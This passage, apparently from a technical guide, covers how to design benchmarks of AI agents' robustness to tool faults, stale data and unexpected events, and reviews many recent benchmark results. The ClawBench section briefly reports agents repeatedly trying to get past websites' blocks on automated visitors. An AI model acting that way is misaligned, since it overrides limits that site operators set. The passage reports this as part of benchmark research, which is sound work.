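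Discarding more than 99% of the sessions could easily have changed the mix of work. Lv and colleagues checked this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. They compared the final tasks with the original sessions by type of task and by the number of user messages, available tools and tool calls. The largest divergence was 0.0448, for the number of available tools. In a separate comparison of task categories across benchmarks, the divergence was 0.146 for RealClawBench and 0.615 for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The two results for RealClawBench show how much a claim to match real demand depends on how researchers make the comparison.

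None of these measures covers what went wrong in a session. Tasks that depended on private services, login details or unstable outside resources were more likely to drop out. Reviewers also repaired or rejected tasks with ambiguous wording or results that varied from run to run. These steps make the grading fairer, but they remove many cases where tools fail or users are unclear. A benchmark can therefore match the mix of requests almost perfectly and still contain very few disturbances.

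Even a complete log can omit possible failures, because it records only what users asked and what happened during the logging period. A year of refund requests might include thousands of timeouts but no case in which the payment service confirms a payment it never sent. Hazard analysis can supply that case. Events that nobody has listed need a different kind of test.

### Where disturbances enter

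Sorting disturbances by where they enter helps a designer spot gaps. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 types of disturbance by whether they affect the text the agent reads, the tools it can choose from, the descriptions it uses to choose, or the result of running a tool. It links each type to a bug report from a software project or to a published study, and tests 21 models on 199 short tasks. Misspelled or reworded text reduced accuracy by less than 5%, misleading tool descriptions by about 40%, and errors from running a tool by about 30%.

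A benchmark limited to typing errors would have missed most of that loss. But a bug report proves only that a failure has happened somewhere. Zhou and colleagues injected an error into the first tool call of every run in the last group, so their results measure how well a model copes once the fault has occurred, not how much accuracy it would lose in ordinary use.

The table uses a broader sorting that also covers longer tasks. The last column suggests where the airline could look for evidence of frequency.

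| Where it enters | Example for the refund agent | Evidence of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| User | The customer gives the wrong flight, or changes her mind after the cancellation | Conversation logs |
| Data | The booking record still shows an old fare | Comparison of records with their original source |
| Tools | The payment service pays but its reply is lost | The payment service's own logs |
| Surroundings | The airline changes its refund rule, or a clerk edits the same booking | Records of policy changes and staff edits |
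| The agent's own state | A saved note from an earlier conversation leads it to use an old card | Transcripts and stored memory |

Besides making typing errors, users may report a device's condition imprecisely or leave an agent's wrong assumption uncorrected, as described in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026). The agent may accept an imprecise report even though it has a tool that could check it. Data can also be current but incomplete. In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, missing data or fields were the most common type of problem, with 38 occurrences.

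For tools, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists faults like the lost reply and the slow ledger, actions that only partly succeed, and conflicts in which another program changes a record after the agent has read it. The agent's state can go wrong too. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) counts 67 faults in how agents handle context and memory, and another 38 in how they track their progress, which can make them skip or repeat actions.

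Some disturbances fit two rows. A slow ledger, for example, is a tool problem for the engineer who maintains it and a data problem for the agent that reads it. The designer needs a fixed rule, such as classifying each disturbance by the component the test alters, because the number of categories can affect the score.

### Weighting the results

A weighted score combines how often each disturbance occurs with how often the system fails under it, because frequency alone doesn't show how much a disturbance matters. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a business software platform and found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. The agent generally recovered from these errors.

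Suppose the airline sorts its refund requests into three conditions. The numbers are invented, and timeouts are unrealistically common to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Condition | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 5% | 450 |
| Timeout | 9% | 10% | 90 |
| Stale record | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| All requests | 100% | 6.0% | 600 |

The expected failure rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate:

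0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.06

Weighting each condition equally gives an average failure rate of (5 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 25%. The 6.0% is an estimate of how many of the airline's requests will fail, while the 25% describes how the agent performs across the test conditions if each matters equally. A developer looking for weaknesses may find the 25% more useful, because the stale-record problem hardly affects the 6.0%. Eliminating every stale-record failure would reduce the expected rate only from 6.0% to 5.4%, but the equal-weight average would fall from 25% to 5%.

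The equal-weight average also depends on how the designer divides the disturbances into categories. If the designer splits timeouts into short and long ones and the agent fails 10% of each, the average falls to 21.25% although the agent has not changed. The expected rate stays at 6.0%.

Lv and colleagues base their main RealClawBench ranking on the share of tasks passed. They also define a score that weights each category's pass rate by its share of real sessions. The weighted score corrects for the overrepresentation of rare categories, which they gave a minimum number of tasks so that they could examine them separately.

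The airline can use the same approach. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about three with stale records, so the airline could instead run 100 tasks for each condition and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real bookings. Zhao describes a general form of this method, importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then reweights the results. The reweighting works only if the stale records in the test resemble those in real bookings and the estimated frequencies are right.

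The share of requests that each disturbance affects is often uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* represents each share as a range that narrows as evidence accumulates, and carries the remaining uncertainty into the final result. If stale records could affect 0.5% to 3% of the airline's requests, and timeouts still affect 9%, the expected failure rate is between 5.7% and 7.1%.

The shares also differ between users. At another airline, where 10% of records are stale and 9% of requests time out, the same agent would fail about 11% of the time. The shares change over time too, so *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends updating the profile after deployment. If a benchmark publishes a failure rate for each condition, rather than only a single total, every airline can calculate its own total from its current shares.

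### Counting severity separately

Like a simple average, the expected failure rate counts all failures equally. Suppose a failure in the clean condition leaves a refund unfinished and costs the airline $5 of staff time, while a failure after a timeout or with a stale record costs it $240 in an extra payout. In 10,000 requests, the 450 clean failures cost $2,250, the 90 timeout failures cost $21,600, and the 60 stale-record failures cost $14,400. Clean requests account for three quarters of the failures but only about 6% of the cost.

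If a designer gives stale records more weight because the failures they cause are severe, the resulting score is neither the share of requests that fail nor the average severity. Zhao therefore treats failure probability and expected severity as separate quantities. Leaving the frequencies alone and reporting severity beside them is clearer.

There is no agreed way to weigh some losses against ordinary successes. If the agent tells a passenger's employer that she cancelled for medical reasons, the airline cannot sensibly offset the disclosure against a few hundred prompt refunds. Zhao's billing claim avoids this problem by setting a separate limit on serious failures, such as disclosing private account information. Such a limit requires the designer to fix a severity scale before testing. ShellBench has no such scale. It records only whether a run met its safety criteria, and Koc and colleagues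 acknowledge that a safe-or-unsafe verdict does not capture how much harm a failure would do.

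## Building tasks with known faults

After choosing a disturbance, the designer needs a way to produce it on demand in a task that already works. If the refund agent cannot pay back $240 when every tool responds normally, its failure with a broken payment service cannot be attributed to the fault. The designer therefore writes a reference solution, a script that completes the fault-free task, and confirms that the grader passes it. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) includes a reference solution with each of its 44 office tasks. Two of those tasks went unsolved under all 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions, and their reference solutions are the evidence that they are hard rather than broken.

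### Specifying the fault

The designer then writes down exactly what will go wrong. For the lost reply in the refund task, the specification might look like this.

| Choice | Lost reply in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Component | The payment service |
| What really happens | The service pays $240 and records it in the ledger |
| What the agent receives | A timeout message |
| Trigger | The first payment call for this booking |
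| Duration | One call, after which the service works normally |
| Way to recover | The ledger shows the payment |

What happens and what the agent receives need separate rows, because a timeout message alone does not show whether the payment went through. Several benchmarks test only calls that never ran. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing customer-service and function-calling benchmarks, and all six of its announced faults, including timeouts, stop the call from running. Zhou and colleagues return an error in place of the result of the agent's first call. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) returns a prepared response without passing the call to the simulated tool. Resending the request is safe in all three designs, so an agent that pays twice after every lost reply could still score well. To detect this, the injection code has to run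 the payment and then discard the reply.

Agents take different routes through a task. A fault tied to "the third call" might hit a booking lookup for one agent and the payment for another, so tying it to an event, such as the first payment call, is better. An agent may also avoid the fault by choosing a different tool for the same job. Zhu and colleagues attach the fault to a group of substitute tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails and the others keep working. Some runs will still end before the agent reaches the fault, so the designer should report how many runs reached it.

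Timing affects how much harm a fault can do. A failed lookup at the start leaves nothing to undo, but a failed payment later in the job can leave the customer with a cancelled booking and no money. Zhou and colleagues always placed the error at the first call, which let them compare types of error fairly, but they did not test errors that occur halfway through a job.

The duration of a fault needs a defined unit. If a ledger lags by two minutes of real time, a slow model may find it up to date at the first check, while a fast one may check five times without seeing the update. A simulated clock that moves forward by a fixed amount with each call gives both models the same delay, measured in calls.

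Results are easiest to interpret when each run has one scheduled fault. Random faults cover more situations, but two agents may face different faults. The designer can reduce this problem by drawing the random numbers in advance, separately for each tool and each attempt. The second payment call then fails for every agent or for none, even if one agent has made extra lookups beforehand.

The designer also has to decide whether to inject the fault between the harness and the service or between the harness and the model. *MiroFlow* (2026), an open-source framework for research agents, applies a "retry-fallback-replay" strategy to all model and tool calls. Such a harness may correct a fault on the service's side before it reaches the model. A fault on the model's side tests the model alone, but it bypasses protection the airline would have in actual use. To support a claim about the deployed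 refund agent, the designer should inject the fault on the service's side.

Finally, every run has to start from the same data, and the agent must not be able to read the fault schedule. In CLAWSBENCH, the simulated services save their databases before each task and can restore them afterwards. The agent's user account has no access to the task files. The log should also separate injected faults from accidental ones. Li and colleagues lost 36 of 7,260 planned trials to failures in their own infrastructure, and counting such failures as the agent's mistakes would bias the results.

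### Four kinds of fault

An announced fault produces an error message, while a silent fault returns a wrong reply that looks normal. Either kind can be temporary, clearing without intervention, or persistent, lasting for the rest of the run. Zhu and colleagues combine these properties into four modes. They ran 400 tasks once in each mode and once without faults, for a total of 2,000 test cases. Their temporary faults affect only the first call to the chosen tool.

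Their main measure, the recovery rate, is how often an agent that encountered the fault then retried, switched to another route or stopped, whichever the situation required. A run can count as a recovery even if the agent later fails the task for another reason. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models that had been warned about possible faults, and the share of tasks that one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed without the warning. That model completed 69.75% of tasks in the clean condition.

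| Fault | Example | Right response | Mean recovery rate, with warning | Tasks completed by DeepSeek V4 Pro, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced, temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable", once | Retry | 81.44% | 68.00% |
| Announced, persistent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Switch tools, or stop if there is no other route | 38.12% | 34.75% |
| Silent, temporary | A confirmed booking with no booking number, once | Notice the error, then retry | About 28% | 12.00% |
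| Silent, persistent | The same bad reply every time | Notice the error, then switch or stop | About 18% | 9.75% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less than two percentage points to announced, temporary faults and about 58 to silent, temporary ones. In both cases a second call returns the correct result, but a silent fault gives the agent no prompt to make that call. A similar pattern appears in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, where many failures occurred because agents did not recover from tool errors or changed records incorrectly while giving a plausible reply.

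With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could often handle faults that they did not handle by default. The warning told the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and instructed it to check whether returned values made sense and to stop and explain if no tool could complete a required step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.50% of tasks with announced, temporary faults, up from 49.00% without the warning and close to the 77.00% it completed in clean conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6.75% to 43.25% on tasks with silent, temporary faults.

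An airline could put the same warning in its refund agent's instructions. But the warning partly describes the right answer, so the benchmark's designer should report results with and without it. The designer should also give the warned agent some tasks without faults, to find out whether it starts to distrust correct data.

### What retries can and cannot fix

Suppose a refund takes ten tool calls and each call fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work the first time is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so at least one fault occurs in 89% of runs. If the agent may retry each failed call r times, and each retry is also independent, the chance that all ten calls eventually work is

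(1 − 0.2^(r+1))¹⁰

| Retries allowed per call | Chance that a call never works | Runs in which all ten calls work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.7% |
| One | 4% | 66.5% |
| Two | 0.8% | 92.3% |

Two retries therefore remove most of the damage. A benchmark of independent, temporary, announced faults may mostly test whether the agent or its harness has a retry loop. If the harness makes both retries automatically, the model will receive an unresolved error in fewer than 8% of runs.

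The result changes if some faults are persistent. Suppose that 5 of the 20 percentage points come from tools that stay broken until the run ends. The chance that ten calls meet no persistent fault is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Retries can't raise the success rate above that, so to do better the agent needs another route or a person's help. The same limit applies if the 5 points are silent faults that the agent doesn't notice, because it never retries those calls.

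Assuming that calls fail independently is also generous, because during a real outage a call that has just failed is more likely than usual to fail again. If an immediate retry fails half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the chance that a call fails twice is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. With one retry per call, only 35% of runs then get through, down from 66.5%. Waiting before the retry may help, but a benchmark can reward waiting only if its outages last for a period of simulated time.

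All these figures are calculated as if retries were harmless. If a repeated call can send a second refund, the agent that gets the most calls through may also pay out the most money by mistake.

### Making sure a right answer exists

When faults are random, an agent's result can depend on luck instead of good decisions. An agent that retries everything will succeed if the fault clears, while one that sensibly switches tools may fail because the second tool also breaks. Chen and colleagues remove part of this luck by fixing in advance which routes can still work. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable and the agent can retry. In another, that tool stays blocked for the whole run, but a substitute works. In the last, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the case on.

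Random faults still occur on tools that are not blocked, but at most twice in a row on the same tool and five times in a run. If a working tool fails twice in a row, the third call will therefore succeed. These limits keep the task solvable, but real services offer no such guarantee.

Chen and colleagues use the scenario with no working route only for training. The benchmarks they adapted give no credit for correctly stopping, so their published scores cover only retrying and switching. Zhu and colleagues give credit for stopping, and their results suggest that models are seriously weak at it. When an announced, persistent fault hit a task with no alternative route, the nine models responded correctly in only 1% to 9% of cases without the warning. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded correctly in 5% of these cases, compared with 68% on tasks where it could replace the broken tool directly.

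A designer needs a complete list of the routes to know which response is right. Zhu and colleagues start with the tools before writing the user's request. A model builds a graph showing which tools need the output of others, and software groups the tools or sequences that can replace each other and lists every valid order. A model then writes the request in ordinary language. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and they keep the task only if the two graphs match.

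For the refund task, the designer can check the result with a few short scripts. A script that reads the ledger after the timeout should pass. A script that ignores the timeout and pays again should fail, and so should one that hands over immediately even though the ledger is available. If the script that pays again passes, either the fault is not working or the grader cannot detect the harm.

When a fault is silent, the task builder must also check that the agent has some way to find out that the data are wrong. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated their bad replies to make each one detectable by common sense, for example with a negative price or a record updated before its creation. In the refund task, a ledger that wrongly shows no payment is a fair test if the payment service also has a status page, because even a competent agent could not discover the error from the ledger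 alone.

Even the best decision can fail when faults are random, so it is useful to calculate what that decision would be. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the available actions in each situation and the probability of each outcome. Solving it gives the workflow with the highest expected success rate.

In an invented example, a payment service reports an error and guarantees that no money has moved. The refund agent has time for one more attempt. Retrying works 80% of the time if the fault has cleared and never works otherwise, while a bank transfer works 70% of the time. If half of such faults clear, a retry succeeds 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8), so the agent should use the transfer. If 90% clear, a retry succeeds 72% of the time and is slightly better. The right response therefore depends on the designer's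 model of the fault, which may be wrong.

ResiliBench has 5,040 tasks built from 30 software tools, and Ao and colleagues prepared four versions of the prompt for each task. Under simulated tool failures, models averaged 62.1% success when the prompt contained the calculated workflow, 54.3% when it contained a deliberately flawed one, and 50.8% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Even flawed instructions were therefore better on average than reasoning prompts. Measuring how much the failures themselves reduced success would require a comparison with runs without them.

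### Damaged replies and combined faults

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares disturbances at different points in a single tool call. It changes the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's reply or the report on whether the call worked. Each of seven models answered 192 clean cases and 2,016 altered ones. The resulting 15,456 records, each one model's output on one version of a task, come from only 48 starting tasks that use 16 simulated tools.

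Average success was 97.9% in clean conditions. It fell to 91.8% with altered tool descriptions, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with runtime faults and 45.5% with damaged replies. Models did worst on damaged replies that were missing evidence, succeeding only 14.2% of the time.

Some of those cases may have had no recoverable answer. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to judge 60 of them. The person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 lightly damaged replies, 14 of 20 with medium damage and only 7 of 20 with heavy damage. For most of the heavily damaged sample, the expected answer was no longer available, and the right response would have been to report the problem. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the low scores do not result from systematically unrecoverable tasks is therefore reasonable for light damage but not for heavy damage.

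The unsolvable cases still cannot explain most of the drop. Heavily damaged replies with missing evidence make up one twelfth of all damaged replies. Even if every model failed all of them, excluding them would raise the average only from 45.5% to 49.6%.

Zheng and colleagues also used a check that takes less work, which counts a case as solvable if at least one model solves it. Only 23 of 48 lightly damaged cases passed, although the person could recover at least part of the answer in every lightly damaged case in the sample. Failure by all the models is therefore weak evidence that a task is unsolvable.

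The same study tested five pairs of disturbances. With medium disturbances, average success was 44.8% when both were present and 62.1% when only the harder one was. With heavy disturbances, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. A designer who tests disturbances separately and takes the worst score would therefore underestimate the damage they do together.

Two disturbances together can push the success rate below the worst single score without making each other worse. If they caused failures independently, the pair's success rate would be roughly the product of the two separate rates. Based on the study's averages, that product is about 55% for medium disturbances and 21% for heavy ones. The pairs did clearly worse than this at medium strength but about the same at heavy strength. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, and each combination of model, pair and strength had only 16 cases.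 The most damaging pairs combined competing evidence in the tool's reply with either similar-looking tools or a contradictory request. In those cases, an early uncertainty made the later one harder to resolve.

### Why some studies find the problem nearly solved

Published results on fault handling seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues report scores near the maximum, while other studies find large drops. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a small test of failure rates, in which an agent fills gaps in a course timetable while the software randomly rejects some of its tool calls. The table compares that test with four of the studies already described.

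| Study | Faults | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One announced, temporary error at the first call | 21, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Success falls by about 30 points on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scheduled faults of four kinds | Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean recovery from 81% down to about 18%, depending on the kind |
| Chen and colleagues | 40% of calls to working tools, up to five faults per run | Seven from four model families | Success falls in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points |
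| Zheng and colleagues | Damaged replies from tools | Seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5% success, against 97.9% in clean conditions |
| Yang and colleagues | 10% or 30% of calls rejected at random | One, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Performance falls at both rates, further at 30% |

The kind of fault explains much of the disagreement. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have looked almost unaffected if all the faults had been announced and temporary, and almost unable to cope if all had been silent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates fault tolerance from consistency across runs and from robustness to reworded requests, but a single score for fault tolerance can still hide a difference this large.

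Chen and colleagues describe their setting as an intentionally severe stress test. At their fault rate, fewer than 1% of ten-call runs would be free of faults if there were no limit on faults per run. In the AgentCE-Bench study, the model took an average of 156 steps per task across the benchmark. If each step made one call, a 10% rejection rate would produce about 16 faults per run. Longer tasks therefore have more faults as well as more work, so it is hard to tell which causes a failure. The timetable domain also has only 54 tasks, one for each combination of length and difficulty, so differences between combinations could easily be due to chance.

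Scoring rules also differ. Zhou and colleagues judge only the agent's next turn after the error, giving full credit for a correct retry and none for telling the user to try again later. In 47% of one 3-billion-parameter model's 808 failures, the model told the user to try again later. In nearly all the rest, it called the wrong tool or supplied the wrong details. Zhu and colleagues allow up to 25 steps, so an agent that hesitates at first can still recover.

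Newer models may also be better at simple retries. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, while the later and slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B lost nothing to announced, temporary faults in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Age is not the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points in Zhu's tests until it received the warning.

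Making models larger does not reliably solve the problem either. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in success on clean tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a general law, especially as they come from several developers.

Extra information can help a model handle faults without making the model larger. Chen and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry and how often runs had recovered from each error. Its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. However, they updated the notes after each run based on whether it had passed the benchmark. A deployed refund agent would need another way to learn whether it had paid the right amount.

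### How closely simulated services match real ones

Researchers can safely break a simulated service, but it may behave differently from the real one. Li and colleagues checked for such differences in their simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They recorded requests and responses from real accounts, sent the same requests to the simulations, and compared the fields, the types of value and the changes to stored data. The finished set has 169 recorded examples and 328 tests. They found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug, and documented 65 peculiarities of the real services.

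Without such a check, an agent can fail because of a bug in the simulation, or pass because the simulation accepts a request the real service would reject. The airline could use the same method by running its reference solution against both the simulated payment service and the test system a payment company provides to its customers.

A simulation that matches the real system in normal use may still fail unrealistically. The comparisons Li and colleagues describe cover the content of responses and their effects on data, but not how long outages last or whether failures come in clusters. For the refund task, the designer also needs records of failures that include the exact error message, whether any money moved, and how long the ledger took to catch up.

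Benchmarks can disagree about how an agent should respond to the same error message. Zhou and colleagues treat access-denied errors (web codes 401 and 403) as temporary, so repeating the call earns full credit. Zhu and colleagues treat code 403 as a persistent fault, so repeating the call never works. Zheng and colleagues note that a permission error is usually not worth retrying. An agent that sensibly stops after reading the message would therefore lose marks in one benchmark for behaviour that another may reward. This probably accounts for little of the 30-point drop, since Zhou and colleagues found only small differences between types of error, but it could mislead a developer who trains an agent on the scores.

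Fault rates also tend to be far higher in tests than in use. The *RECEIPT* logs contain one timeout in about 650 calls. At that rate, only 1.5% of ten-call runs would contain a timeout, and almost none would contain two. At the 20% rate from the retry calculation, 62% of ten-call runs contain at least two faults. An airline cannot correct for this by giving the faulty runs less weight, because most of them test how the agent copes with repeated faults rather than a single one. It should schedule one fault in each run for the main estimate and report runs with several faults as a separate stress test.

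Zheng and colleagues expect their general finding, that success without disturbances does not predict success with them, to hold for live services. They are less confident that the exact percentages will hold, because live services add logins, usage limits, lasting side effects and error messages that vary between companies.

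## Testing responses to unanticipated events

Developers can prepare an agent for any fault a benchmark has made public, so a good score on that fault is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an unanticipated event.

### New to the system or new to the designer

An event can be new to the system even though the designer planned it. Suppose the designer secretly switches a payment service from dollars to cents. The designer knows the right response, can write a grader for it and can repeat the run a hundred times. The results are evidence of how the agent responds to that change without preparation. If the designer adds other kinds of events, the results also give some evidence about how the agent would respond to events it has not yet encountered. The model may still have relevant knowledge, because training on web text covers dollars and cents, but a human clerk would have that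 knowledge too.

An event that is new to the designer can only arise on its own, during a trial on live systems or after deployment. Nobody has specified the right response in advance, so people have to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards, and they may disagree. The event may never recur, which makes it hard to separate the agent's skill from luck. A live trial can show what happened, such as how many unplanned events the agent met in a month and how many it handled acceptably, but it cannot guarantee how the agent will handle the next one.

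### Changing worlds and hidden rules

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. Time passes while the model is thinking, and messages arrive on a schedule set by the scenario writers. These events change the simulated world independently of the agent, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying software.

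Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are two altered copies of a 160-scenario subset. One copy changes tool interfaces and adds random tool errors and irrelevant events such as spam. In the other, the agent must use the apps through other agents that control them.

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the highest overall score, 42.1%. It scored 40.4% on scenarios that require adapting to new events and 35.4% on the copies with added noise. Its average over the five groups of human-written scenarios was 48.2%, so the noise lowered its score by about 13 percentage points if the 160-scenario subset is typical. It scored zero on scenarios with deadlines, where no model exceeded 8.5%. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the model's thinking time, GPT-5 scored 34.4% on the same scenarios, so some of its failures came from responding too late.

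Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every scenario, although people took longer than all the models. This is hard to reconcile with the deadline scenarios, where much of GPT-5's failure was due to slowness, so the annotators may have worked without time pressure.

Gaia2 also gives agents a lot of help noticing events. In one example, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend and to update the calendar if the friend suggests a different property or time, so the agent knows about the possible change in advance. The harness also inserts notifications of important events into the model's input before its next step. These scenarios test whether an agent can change its plan, but the tool errors that Gaia2 adds are closer to unanticipated events.

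In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, some squares change according to hidden rules when the player interacts with them. If the player has plenty of energy, such a square turns into a key fragment half the time. If the player's energy is low and there is a hazard next to the square, the square becomes another hazard. The player knows from the instructions that the world may change and that observations may be misleading, but has to discover how by experiment.

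The best win rates were 50%, 42% and 38% on the small, medium and large grids. It is hard to judge how poor these are without a human baseline or a calculated best strategy. The player needs three key fragments, but the standard map contains only two. The third has to come from a square whose contents depend partly on chance, so even a perfect player might lose some games.

A player can spend energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. The stronger models did most of this in the opening steps and then mainly moved around, even though conditions kept changing. A refund agent with the same habit would read the refund policy at the start of a conversation and miss a change made ten minutes later.

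Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested disturbances one at a time, and the results were erratic. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the software moved it to another square every ten steps, possibly because being moved helped it explore. But each win rate comes from five games, so a single win changes it by 20 percentage points.

### Unfamiliar software and surprising videos

Software can be unfamiliar to an agent even if nothing changes during the run. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin et al., 2026) introduces 100 tasks in five professional applications that other benchmarks rarely cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise in them completed more than 80%.

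The comparison with non-experts is useful because specialists would have had the advantage of knowing the software. But unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for the gap. The tasks also require agents to follow events over time, interpret graphics and reason about three-dimensional shapes. An agent that does these things poorly would also fail in familiar software. To isolate the effect of novelty, Vysotskyi and colleagues would need equally visual tasks in applications familiar to the agents.

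BlackSwanSuite tests whether models can revise a first impression. Its designers, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Nanyang Technological University, took more than 1,600 YouTube videos of mishaps and divided each into the events before, during and after the surprise. In one video, a man near a Christmas tree swings a pillow, apparently at someone, but knocks ornaments off the tree and onto a woman.

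In one task, the model sees the beginning and end of a video and has to work out what happened in between. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and people 90%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle*. In another task, the model sees the whole video and has to reconsider its earlier guess. GPT-4o scored 60% and people scored 92%.

Some of the difficulty was in seeing what happened. Replacing the perception of another model, LLaVA-Video, with detailed descriptions written by people raised its performance by 6.4%, and further explanations added 3.6%. These results are from 2025, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. Later models may also have trained on the videos, which were already public, and a new test would have to account for that.

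### Live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 144 live websites with 153 everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs. The unexpected events come from the sites themselves, which change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and try to keep automated programs out. To avoid placing real orders, the test software records the contents of the final request and blocks it before it reaches the website.

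Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. None of the eight models could complete 68 of the tasks. Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, still listed 33.3% as the top score in July 2026. The first results for a second version, which uses a different scoring method, had appeared in ClawBench's release notes that May. The leading system, GLM-5.1 in the Hermes harness, reached the final request in 48.5% of tasks but scored only 18.5%, so it often submitted something the grader did not accept.

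Some runs show clear failures of resilience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. In many failed runs, the agent repeatedly tried to get past a block on automated visitors or submit a form when it should have recognised that the approach would not work.

Other failures are harder to interpret. Many agents reached the final confirmation page and stopped. ClawBench counts this as a failure because the user had asked for the whole task, but OpenAI said Operator should have asked for confirmation before it bought the eggs. A low score may also reflect websites' decisions to exclude bots, and an agent should not overcome that exclusion just by adapting better.

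The table compares the five tests.

| Test | What is unexpected | Model score | Human result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, by Froger and colleagues | Events and tool errors during the run | 42.1% (GPT-5) | An average annotator can solve every scenario | February 2026, with 2025 models |
| Grid game, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Hidden rules, false signals and changing conditions | 50%, 42% and 38%, by grid size | None reported | February 2026 |
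| Running the Gauntlet, by Vysotskyi and colleagues | Unfamiliar professional software | 19.1% (best agent) | Over 80% for non-experts | June 2026 |
| BlackSwanSuite, reported by The Decoder | A twist in a video | 65% explaining it, 60% revising a guess (GPT-4o) | 90% and 92% | 2025 |
| ClawBench, by Zhang and colleagues | Whatever the live websites do | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | A person completed every task | April 2026 |

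The human results come from different procedures. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks that a person had completed, so their human success rate had to be 100%. People could fail the Gauntlet tasks, so the figure of more than 80% is a better baseline. Low model scores also reflect the ordinary difficulty of the tasks, not just the effect of surprises. Gaia2 helps to separate the two because it has the same scenarios with and without noise, whereas a failed ClawBench run may have nothing to do with a surprise.

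### Secret families of disturbances

To preserve some surprise, a benchmark designer should keep whole families of disturbances secret. A family is a group of disturbances with the same cause and the same kind of solution. Hiding only individual tasks is not enough, because a rule that solves a public task may also solve a secret one. For example, if a public task has a timeout on the first payment and a secret task has one on the second, the same rule solves both.

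The secret fault families need authors who do not work for the developer and have not seen the faults used during development, because authors who know those faults are likely to write variations on them. A referee who can see both sets should then check for overlap by comparing what the agent has to notice and do, since two faults with different error messages may require the same response.

Next, people who do not know about the fault attempt each task with the same information and tools as the agent. If most fail, the task may be unfair, and the agent's failure means little. If most succeed, their success rate becomes the human baseline. Reviewing a task is a weaker check than attempting it, since a reviewer who knows about the fault may overestimate how easy it is to spot. Even review is uncommon. Only seven of the 26 benchmarks that Koc and colleagues compared with ShellBench report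 that at least two people checked every task.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the text of every secret task, so the tester needs an agreement that nobody will read the tasks or train on them. The tester should give the developer a score for each task family but no transcripts. The tester should also limit the number of submissions, because a developer who submits 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best score has partly fitted the agent to the secret families.

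Once someone publishes a fault family or shows its transcripts to the developer, the family should move from the secret set to the development faults. The designer can plan for this by releasing some tasks at the start. For example, Koc and colleagues have marked 20 of their 100 tasks for public release so that outsiders can inspect examples, while the other 80 stay private.

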